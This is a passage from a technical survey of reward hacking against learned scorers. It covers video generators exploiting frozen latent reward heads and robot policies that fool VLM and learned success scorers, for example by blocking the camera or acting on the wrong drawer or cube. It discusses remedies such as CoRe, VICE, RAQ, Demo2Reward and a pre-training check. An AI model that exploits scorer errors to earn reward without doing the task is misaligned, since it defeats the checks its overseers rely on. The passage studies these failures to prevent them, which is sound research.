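- No decoder stands between the generator's latents and the scorer. A change can therefore raise the score whether or not it improves the decoded video.
- The gradient has a short path. It reaches the generator through a single denoising step, and through the same features that the scorer reads.

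The first reason also applies to pixels, so it explains the difference from text more than the difference from ordinary image scorers. The last reason seems especially important, because the blocks below the frozen head belong to the generator and change with every update. Training can therefore raise the score by altering the scorer's features as well as the video. No experiment separates the three reasons, but the choice of block matters. The generator's dynamic degree fell below 30 after 850 updates with features from block 8, and after 290 updates with features from block 16.

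The damage is also hard to notice during training, because it happens in noisy latents that nobody decodes or looks at.

### Refitting the scorer as the generator changes

CoRe, the proposed remedy, keeps training the head. Before each generator update, the head gets ten updates on fresh samples from the current generator. Each uses a better dataset video $x^{+}$, a worse one $x^{-}$ and a generated one $\hat x$, all for the same prompt and with the same amount of noise. With $\ell$ for the score before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

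$$\mathcal{L}_R=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^{+})}\right)\right]+0.5\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\ell(x^{-})-\ell(x^{+})}\right)\right]$$

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. The first lowers the score of generated videos relative to good ones, so an exploit loses its advantage soon after it appears. On its own, this term would only train the head to distinguish dataset videos from generated ones, like the adversarial scorers covered in a later section. The second term keeps the head ranking dataset videos by quality, including motion quality.

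The generator's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\;\ell(x^{+})-\ell(\hat x)\big)\right]+\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-e^{-\|z(\hat x)-z(x^{+})\|^2/2\sigma^2}\right]+\lambda_{\text{fm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$$

The first part drops to zero once the generated video scores as high as the good one, which happened on 44% of updates. The generator gains nothing by scoring higher. The second part, the kernel anchor, pulls the generated video's features $z$ towards those of the good video. The third is the ordinary training loss on dataset videos, as in the anchored run above.

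One ablation, which Su and colleagues call "unanchored", refits the head but uses a fixed target score of 0.9 and no kernel anchor.

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.06 | 67.91 | 60.34 | 96.35 |
| Refitted head, unanchored, step 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 59.56 | 95.59 |
| Refitted head, unanchored, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 64.03 | 97.50 |
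| CoRe, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 64.47 | 92.89 |

Refitting alone did not prevent the collapse. The unanchored version first gained motion and then lost nearly all of it, ending with fewer moving videos than training against the frozen scorer produced after 1,000 steps. Even with recent training data, the head barely separated generated videos from dataset ones. Their scores stayed near 0.55, well short of the 0.9 target, so every update kept pushing the generator to raise them. Replacing that target with the score of a matching good video kept dynamic degree at 69.4, close to its starting value.

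The kernel anchor added another 12 to 15 points. Su and colleagues explain that it makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the matching dataset video. Much of CoRe's extra motion therefore comes from imitation rather than the reward, as in GraftOOD.

CoRe does not restore picture quality. Imaging quality fell from 67.91 before training to 64.40 after, and the appendix lists about 61 for two runs with the same objective. The anchors may be part of the cause, because they draw the generator towards the look of its 480p training videos. Even among videos without motion, imaging quality fell from 70.4 to 66.2.

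VBench's total score, which combines these measures with others such as prompt following, rose from 83.96 to 84.92. The whole run took about 8 GPU-hours, which makes the method cheap to try. However, the implementation details describe only 100 generator updates under the final objective. That is too few to show that CoRe would stay stable over the 1,000 steps in which the frozen scorer did most of its damage. (Refitting a scorer also helps with robots, as the next section describes.)

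### Robot videos that fool general-purpose scorers

Some video generators act as simulators for robots. Given a camera image and an instruction, they generate footage of a robot carrying out the instruction, which developers can use for planning or for training a controller. A good-looking video is useless for either purpose if the robot never completes the task. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes physical plausibility and task completion among its rewards.

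Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained such generators on two scorers made for ordinary video, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards moved within a narrow range and the videos hardly improved. Among the generated videos, they found four kinds of failure that still earned credit:

- Blur, shadows or an obstructed view hid physical defects. One video was supposed to show two arms separating a red can and a silver can. VideoAlign gave it 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality and 0.35 for matching the prompt.
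- The robot hardly moved. A video of an arm adjusting a sofa cushion got 2.76 out of 5 from UnifiedReward-Flex for matching the prompt and 3.47 for physics.
- The generator simplified the background, which leaves less to get wrong. A workshop scene got 0.80 for visual quality and 0.76 for matching the prompt from VideoAlign.
- The video broke physical laws. One of a robot opening a tissue box got 3 out of 5 for physics from UnifiedReward-Flex, but only 1 for matching the prompt.

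The cases vary in strength. A score of 2.76 out of 5 is not high, and the tissue-box video got the lowest possible mark for matching the prompt. The scorers sometimes detected the failure, but adding up the separate scores lets a high mark for a clean picture offset a low mark for an unfinished task. Because the rewards did not rise steadily, the cases are better evidence that the scorers make errors a generator could exploit than that training exploited them.

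### An agent as the scorer

Li, Lin and colleagues replace the single score with an investigation by a VLM. The VLM first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction, so that the instruction cannot lead it to describe events that did not happen. Separately, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of required actions, objects and outcomes. It then compares the two and goes back to particular frames or enlarged regions where the comparison is unclear. For further evidence, one tool tracks points through the video and another measures how far the footage departs from a separate video model's predictions. A last check looks for missed requirements and contradictions.

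The VLM's verdicts become three numbers between 0 and 1, for task completion ($T$), physical plausibility ($P$) and visual quality ($V$), and a formula combines them:

$$R=(0.7\,T+0.2\,P+0.1\,V)(0.5+0.5\,P)$$

A half-finished task with good physics and a clear picture has $T=0.45$ and $P=V=1$, which gives a reward of 0.615. A complete failure that looks perfect would still get 0.3. The agent therefore applies a gate that sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows failure or if something essential isn't visible in the video.

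The test used 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome, and 20 that showed at least some progress. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex each gave a positive reward to all of the first 60. The agent gave a positive reward to none of those 60 when its VLM was Doubao 2.1 Pro, and to 3 when it was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Without the gate, those counts rose to 48 and 51. The full agent wrongly gave zero reward to one of the 20 progress clips with Qwen and made no such errors with Doubao.

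The two scorers' weakness is less serious than the comparison suggests, because under GRPO a failure with a small positive reward still becomes less likely if other samples for the prompt did better. The gate matters most when every sample fails. An ordinary scorer would then reinforce the best-looking failure, whereas the agent gives every sample zero, so the generator learns nothing from the group.

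The test also favoured the agent. The agent's designers had revised it over 16 versions using the same clips, and the labels came from an automatic process rather than from people. Training with the agent raised the overall scores of three generators on a robot-video benchmark by 1.2 to 1.8 points. But those runs also used a new way of exploring varied movements, and there was no matched run with an ordinary scorer to isolate the agent's contribution. Li, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that gains on video benchmarks do not establish that a robot controlled with such a model would perform better.

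## Robots that only look successful to the scorer

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. They used a reward learned from people who watched two short video clips at a time and chose the one that looked closer to a successful grasp. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and quotes OpenAI's account.

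The people labeling the robot's behavior saw its hand from a single viewpoint, where a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. They were fooled, and the reward model learned their mistake. Collecting more labels from the same viewpoint would not have helped, because the labels were wrong. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

### What one camera cannot show

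A camera places a point with sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ at the image position

$$(u,v)=\left(\frac{fX}{Z},\;\frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ leaves the result unchanged, so a pixel fixes a line of sight but not a distance along it. Shadows and familiar sizes give hints about distance, but contact is harder to see because the hand often hides the place where it would touch the object.

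A second camera can show how far the hand is from the object. Suppose the focal length $f$ is 500 pixels, the hand is 0.9 metres from the first camera, and the object is directly behind it at 1 metre. In the image from a camera 20 centimetres to the side, the two appear about 11 pixels apart. A camera viewing them from the side, also from 1 metre away, would show the 10-centimetre gap as 50 pixels.

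A one-millimetre gap, however, would cover only half a pixel, so confirming contact requires other evidence, such as a reading from a touch or force sensor in the fingers, or a gripper that stops closing before its fingers meet. Lifting the arm is also a good test, since a held object comes up with it.

Robot scorers often get less information than the policy does. In one set of experiments by Liang and colleagues, the policies used an external camera and a wrist camera, but Robometer scored only the external view. Learned scorers can also give credit when the view is blocked, as the robot videos in the previous section showed.

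Position sensors alone are not enough to judge success. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) rewarded a robot for moving its gripper to the position where a cloth should end up draped over a box. The gripper moved straight there, but the cloth did not cover the box properly.

### Success classifiers and VICE

Before general-purpose scorers existed, developers often trained a separate success classifier for each task. The user supplied images of the finished task, and usually images of failures too. The reward was $\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the classifier's success probability for state $s$. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal.

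Such a classifier is unreliable in states unlike its training images. If it was trained only on images of a mug on a coaster and a mug elsewhere on the table, it may assign a high probability of success when the arm hides both the mug and the coaster. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to adopt that pose more often. Singh and colleagues note that preventing this with a fixed classifier would require failure examples from every kind of state the robot could reach, which nobody can collect in advance.

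VICE (variational inverse control with events), a method from 2018, gets the missing failure examples from the policy itself. As *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the user provides only success images, and every state the policy visits during practice enters the classifier's training set with the label "failure". The classifier trains on the enlarged set before the policy practises again, so an exploit should lose its reward soon after the policy finds it.

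Some of these labels are false, because the visited states include real successes. The method can still work. If training uses equal numbers of success images and visited states, the ideal classifier gives

$$p(s)=\frac{p_{\text{goal}}(s)}{p_{\text{goal}}(s)+p_{\pi}(s)}$$

where $p_{\text{goal}}(s)$ is how often a state appears among the success images and $p_{\pi}(s)$ is how often the policy visits it. An exploit that never appears among the success images gets zero. A real success that makes up 10% of the success images and 1% of visited states gets 0.91. As the policy improves and reaches that state 10% of the time, its score falls to 0.5.

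The classifier in the original version of VICE also uses the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of the robot's action $a$. It has the form $e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s))$, and the learned function $f$ serves as the reward. In theory, $f$ converges to the log-probability of success. Until then, the policy is trained on a reward that changes with every update. A classifier trained on few success images can also memorize them and reject everything the robot does, including its real successes.

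Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023), in *REBOOT*, call instability and mode collapse common problems with adversarial methods such as VICE. They trained a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects, with 400 success images per task, and found two additions to the classifier's training essential:

- Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the target 0.7, which discourages abrupt changes between the two classes.
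- A gradient penalty adds $10\,(\|\nabla_x D(x)\|-1)^2$ to the loss, where $D(x)$ is the classifier's output for image $x$. This keeps small changes to the image from causing large jumps in the score.

Both also gave the policy a smoother reward. This resembles Kim and Sim's remedy for image generators, which lowers the reward where the score changes sharply.

### Asking a person about the highest-rated states

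Singh and colleagues say that VICE usually needs about 50,000 success images when the input is a camera image, plus millions of robot steps. Their method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), replaces most of the images with occasional questions to a person.

The robot practises with a classifier trained on a small set of examples. At fixed intervals, RAQ shows a person an image of the state that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and the person answers yes or no. The classifier trains on the answer, and the robot resumes practice.

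A common alternative is to ask about the state where the classifier is least certain, but this did not work well. The exploits that matter are false positives, so they are among the states the classifier rates highest. Asking about those states checks the classifier on the states the policy is being trained to reach.

Singh and colleagues also combined the two approaches in VICE-RAQ, which treats all visited states as failures, as VICE does, and adds any state the person confirms to the success images. They tested it on a physical robot arm, starting with 80 success images per task. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

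| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ | Questions | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 25 | 1.5 hours |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 4 hours |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75 | 3 hours |

VICE-RAQ was the only method that learned all three tasks, and it needed at most 155 labels per task. The differences between VICE and RAQ are less informative, because both varied a lot from run to run in simulation.

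Exploitation may not be the only reason the fixed classifier failed. In a simulated door-opening task, it failed in almost every run, but so did a correct reward given only for success. Such a reward gives the robot no guidance until it succeeds by chance, so part of VICE-RAQ's advantage probably comes from its smoother reward, which also used mixup.

The answers also depend on what the person can see. If a robot hand blocks the camera, the person could wrongly answer "yes", as happened in 2017.

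### A VLM that rewarded unfinished work

A VLM scorer needs only a written description of the task, but it can have the same weakness. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The scorer, an open VLM called Qwen3-VL, processed the video so far and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm did not complete the task in any of the five runs.

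The VLM often signalled success too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut. Among clips cut from demonstrations, it marked 5.3% of those showing an unfinished task as successful, but only 0.6% of those showing a completed one. Under the growth condition for weak optimization, a reward with these error rates favours failure over success.

In this run, the VLM gave a reward at every time step, so the policy could collect many false rewards in one episode. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this setup to make the effect clear. In their other experiments, the VLM scored each episode once, at the end.

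The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the VLM and leaves its weights unchanged. It starts with a few demonstrations, labelled at each time step to show whether the task is complete. It then makes a clip from the start of the demonstration to each time step, so each demonstration gives many labelled clips.

Another VLM then sees the current instruction, its error rates, one labelled demonstration and five clips that the scorer misjudged. It proposes a new instruction, and Demo2Reward keeps the proposal if it raises

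$$\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the scorer rejects, and TPR is the share of completed clips that it accepts. Lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point therefore counts as much as raising TPR from 0 to 100%. An instruction that makes the scorer reject every clip would get 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers after finding one, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches of 100 steps each and kept the best result.

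| Task | Completed clips accepted, before | After | Unfinished clips accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

The false positives disappeared, but the scorer still missed most successes on three of the four tasks. These figures were also measured on the same demonstrations that guided the search. Every unfinished clip shows part of an attempt that later succeeded, so the clips lack many failures a policy could produce, such as placing the wrong object. The scorer could still count such failures as successes, despite its false-positive rate of zero on these clips.

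Some of the new instructions make obvious sense. The one for the can requires the gripper to have let go and stopped moving, which rules out a reward during pick-up. Others don't match the task. One for closing a box with a lid requires the box to be off the table, and another describes a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues think such wording fits how the VLM perceives the scene, in which case a developer can't judge an instruction just by reading it.

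Policies trained with the new instructions generally did better, with success rates up to 40% higher in one set of simulated tasks. Missed successes slow learning, but they are less dangerous than false positives because they don't reward the policy for doing something else. As long as failures get no reward, the policy still gets more reward by succeeding, even if the scorer misses most successes.

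Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher with the optimized instruction than with the original one. Training with the optimized instruction matched the results of training with a reward based on the arm's measured position.

### RoboReward and Robometer on a physical robot

The demonstrations in that study show how often a scorer errs on existing footage. Liang and colleagues counted errors while a policy was training on the scorer, which is a more direct test of the errors that optimization leads to.

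A physical arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The starting policy, a general-purpose robot controller called π0, succeeded 20% of the time. Training left π0's weights unchanged and adjusted only how the noise from which it generates movements was chosen. The scorer's output was used both as the reward and to determine when an episode had succeeded. With Robometer, an episode counted as a success if the success probability was above 0.6, and with RoboReward, if the grade was 5 out of 5.

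| Scorer | Correct success declarations | False ones | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm moved an object other than the bowl. The robot lost one point at every step until the scorer registered success, and a progress reward of at most one point partly offset this loss. A false success therefore earned the robot a high progress reward and ended the losses. It also reset the scene before the robot could practise the rest of the task.

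The policy still improved from 20% to 55%, although 88% of RoboReward's success declarations were false. False successes don't always prevent learning, but they probably made it slower and less reliable here.

The result was worse on a longer task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot in the dish rack and then cover the pot with its lid. The scorer decided when the robot could move on to the lid. The starting policy often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often graded this 5 out of 5. After training with RoboReward, the robot dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer as the scorer, the success rate reached 70%.

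Each scorer judged footage from its own training run, so the counts do not show how the two would rate the same videos. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to grade whole episodes, but here a single score of 5 could end an episode early. If a scorer wrongly declares success in 5% of checks and the errors are independent, 30 checks produce at least one false success 79% of the time.

RoboReward did no better in Gumbsch and colleagues' simulated tasks, where no version they tried led to consistent success. They suspect that its training on real footage transfers poorly to simulation. Robometer also produces false positives on other tasks, as the next section describes.

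### Scoring imagined footage

Physical practice is slow, so some developers train robots inside a world model, a video generator that predicts the camera footage the robot's actions would produce. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL to judge whether the robot succeeded in these generated videos.

The policy can exploit errors in two networks. The scorer can misjudge a video, and the world model can show a success that the same actions would not produce in reality. One common defect in the world model was ghosting, in which an object the robot had moved reappeared in its original place.

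Wang and colleagues check every declared success by generating the video again from the same actions but with fresh noise. If the VLM labels the new video a failure, the attempt has no effect on the policy update. This check can catch a success that depends on a lucky draw of noise, but not an error that the world model or the VLM makes every time, such as accepting the wrong object in both videos.

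The scorers' accuracy was measured on about 10,000 attempts per group of tasks, taken from an ordinary robot simulator with known outcomes, not from the world model. Precision is the share of attempts the scorer labeled successful that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that it labeled successful.

| Tasks | Qwen3-VL precision | Qwen3-VL recall | Robometer precision | Robometer recall |
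|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| New goals | 61.1% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |

On tasks with new goals, 39% of the successes Qwen3-VL declared were false, compared with 73% for Robometer. Accuracy could be even lower on imagined footage, because it contains ghosts and other defects that do not occur in the simulator.

The next table shows how policies performed in the simulator after training on footage generated by one of two world models, averaged over four groups of tasks. One model's training data included no footage of these tasks, and the other's included ten demonstrations per group.

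| Scorer | World model without task footage | World model with ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-VL with the repeat check | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL alone | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Robometer alone | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations | 31.7% | 40.0% |

The small classifier made the policy worse in seven of the eight combinations of task group and world model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the classifier had learned from clean demonstrations but had to judge imperfect generated videos. It also stopped at the first segment it accepted in each video, so one false positive was enough for the video to count as a success.

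The repeat check added less than three percentage points on average and increased the time spent generating videos by about 30%. It helped most on long tasks, where errors in the imagined footage have more time to build up.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies for a physical arm entirely on imagined footage, with Qwen3-VL as the scorer. Across four tasks with 30 real trials each, the average success rate rose from 50.0% to 71.7%. The gains ranged from 10 percentage points for stacking blocks to 30 for putting a spoon in a bowl and a cup in a pot. Any false successes that remained in training did not prevent a substantial improvement.

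## Robots that act on the wrong object while success rises

In a wrong-object failure, a robot performs the instructed action on an object that the instruction did not name. As the previous section described, RoboReward gave full marks to a robot that moved the wrong object, yet the policy still improved. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues measured the effect of such scoring errors on the policy. Training on a learned scorer made wrong-object failures more common while the success rate rose, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the problem.

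### The drawer experiments

A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An execution counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. In most of the other failures, the arm made little progress with any drawer. These labels came from the simulator's record of joint positions, which the scorer had no access to.

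The starting diffusion policy had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of test episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained it with PPO, a policy-gradient method, for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. A frozen scorer rated each episode when it ended. A control used the same starting policy, optimizer and number of episodes, but its reward was the true task completion, measured as how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a share of 54 mm. The table shows the changes over 512 test episodes, in percentage points.

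| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend about three to five points on either side of these figures. Wrong-object failures rose by 9 to 14 points in each of the five Robometer runs, while the change in the control runs ranged from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.1. Three further runs with each of these two rewards showed the same pattern. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control (interval 5.0 to 11.6). Only the reward differed, so this is strong evidence that the reward caused the increase.

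In the published recipe from the previous section, the robot loses a point at every step until Robometer registers success. In a separate set of drawer episodes, the success test fired on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also fired earlier on those failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. A robot that opens the wrong drawer therefore stops losing points sooner than one that succeeds.

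Part of the problem also does not show up in the success rate, because an execution counts as a success even if the arm opens both drawers. Success rose by 10.0 points over the eight Robometer runs, and 5.1 of those points came from executions in which the arm opened both drawers. In the control, such executions accounted for 3.7 of the 14.5 points gained. Successes in which the arm left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points under Robometer, compared with 10.8 in the control.

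Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second drawer layout, starting from a policy that had already trained on scores from both RoboReward and Robometer. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Training on true completion raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. They also compared each test episode before and after Robometer training. Over five runs, 302 episodes changed from another kind of failure to success, 189 changed from another kind of failure to a wrong-object failure, and only 45 changed from success to a wrong-object failure. Robometer training therefore mostly turned other kinds of failure into successes or wrong-object failures, and less often made the policy switch from the right drawer to the wrong one.

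The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training. They tested the starting policy in 120 trials and the policies trained with each reward in another 120, split across three training runs. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after the control. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% after the control. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points, so the physical trials are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

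### Why the scorer looked accurate

Developers often judge a scorer by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

On the starting policy's 512 executions, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, it was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

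$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $A_{\text{all}}$ compares successes with all failures, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares them with wrong-object failures only, and $A_{\text{other}}$ with the remaining failures. The weight $\lambda$ is the proportion of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of these and 352 others, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, and the average works out as

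$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850$$

The easy failures dominate the overall AUROC because there are five times as many of them as wrong-object failures. A scorer that rated every wrong-object failure above every success would still get 0.76 on these executions if it did as well as Robometer on the easy failures. On the second layout, across all executions from the starting policy and the trained ones, the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, worse than chance, while the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 executions that Robometer scored highest there, 13 were wrong-object failures.

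Lee and colleagues found that a scorer's accuracy correlated with the success rate of the resulting policies. That correlation does not rule out robots acting on the wrong object, because the success rate rose here too.

Luo and colleagues gave Robometer the same drawer footage with different instructions to find out what it was responding to. The table shows the mean scores.

| Instruction | Successes (middle drawer opened) | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer opened) |
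|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer can tell opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it scored footage of the middle drawer opening even higher than before, and still higher than footage of the top one. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, giving average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

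The training data may explain this. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to take the instruction into account by pairing videos with instructions from different tasks and setting the progress target for those pairs to zero. Many of these pairs probably differ in the action or the scene as well as the object, so a model can learn to score them low without identifying the object named in the instruction. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

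Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, make a related criticism of RoboReward, arguing that a progress grade does not test whether the scorer understands the scene. They also train their own scorer to grade answers to questions about each video, so that it has to recognize the objects and actions.

Robometer did better in a broader test, in which Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of real robots (*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*). In many of the videos, the robot used the wrong object, chose the wrong destination or moved without achieving anything. Robometer scored few of these failures as high as the median successful execution of the same task, while TOPReward scored at least half of them that high. Robometer was also among the scorers most likely to lower their progress estimate after a wrong placement, but it did so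 at most half the time. The objects in those videos may have been easier to tell apart than two drawers in one cabinet. The test also compares failures with a typical success, but a failure can become more common during training even if it scores much lower.

### Why both outcomes became more common

On the starting policy's drawer executions, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Both classes scored far above the overall mean, so under the earlier rule for weak optimization, both should become more common.

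This is the same situation as with the better scorer in the earlier invented example, where look-alikes gained share before successes replaced them. By the same rule, wrong-object failures should begin to decline once the policy's mean score passes 0.61, but the mean was only about 0.46 after training. More training might therefore have eventually reduced these failures, but it would also have given the policy more chances to find wrong-object executions with higher scores.

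Luo and colleagues also used the reweighting formula to estimate how large the changes would be. They gave high-scoring executions of the starting policy more weight until the mean score had risen as much as it did in training. The reweighting predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2.

A second set of experiments tested the formula under stronger optimization. Training left the network frozen and changed only how often the policy used each of 24 fixed noise patterns to generate its movements. With Robometer as the scorer and GRPO as the optimizer, wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 test episodes in one run and from 14 to 53 in another. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. This overoptimization came from the same kind of scoring error that had accompanied rising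 success in the main experiments.

These experiments covered both of the study's tasks, two scorers and two optimizers. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. The predictions used the score gain from each completed run, so this result shows that the formula describes the trade-off between outcomes well, but not that it can forecast a whole run. Subtracting the overall mean score from the mean score of wrong-object failures doesn't require the score gain. In the drawer runs with Robometer, of which there were only five, that difference had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

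### Predictions for three stacking layouts

The second task was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a slightly different red. Luo and colleagues noticed that the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, since it largely switched cubes when they swapped the two. If training strengthens the policy's preference for one position, stacks of the cube there replace stacks of the other cube. The mean score of decoy stacks should therefore be compared with that of target stacks, rather than with that of all executions.

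When both cubes were reddish, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second of the two positions, so training should increase decoy stacks only when the decoy was in that position. When the decoy was blue, the cube's colour mattered more than its position. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three layouts before training, then ran Robometer training at least three times on each.

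| Layout | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, target stacks | Mean score, all | Predicted increase in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No | 18% → 0% |

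All three predictions were correct. In the first layout, a control that rewarded only true success eliminated decoy stacks, so the scorer caused their rise to 69%. In the other two layouts, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. The same scorer helped or hurt depending on the cubes' positions and the decoys used in training.

The table also shows that the prediction depends on choosing the right comparison. Decoy stacks outscored the average execution in all three layouts, so the rule from the drawer task would have predicted an increase every time and been wrong twice. The third layout also required assuming that the policy chooses one position for both decoy colours. If it had chosen separately for each colour, the target's share of stacks should have fallen with the near-red decoy, but it rose by 52 points. These layouts did test the explanation, but the tests relied on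 a good understanding of how the policy chose a cube.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a developer can run before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test episodes.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Run the proposed scorer on all of them.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the executions they would replace. If the wrong-object mean is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

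The check needed between 120 and 512 executions, while a single training run used 5,040. A simulator can label the executions automatically, and for a physical robot a person can label them by watching the videos. On the starting policy's 120 physical trials, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning there too.

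It was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues used it, including two studies of the repair described below. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. The nine studies are not fully independent, because four used the same starting policy on the same drawer layout and another four used the same stacking policy.

The check also predicts only whether wrong-object failures will rise or fall, not by how much. The mean reward for wrong-object failures was only 0.07 above the overall mean with Robometer's published recipe, and 0.29 above it with Robometer's success probability. Yet both rewards increased wrong-object failures by about 11 points.

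If the check gives a warning, limiting how far training moves the policy won't solve the problem. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures kept rising as the policy moved further from its starting point, so a smaller change reduces the gains along with the failures. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the problem worse, as the difference had an AUROC of just 0.19 between successes and wrong-object failures.

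Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 drawer executions that the simulator had labelled. With this classifier as the reward, training the policy from the second starting point raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But this approach needs new labelled examples for each task, a requirement that general-purpose scorers are meant to remove.

### Putting the other objects back

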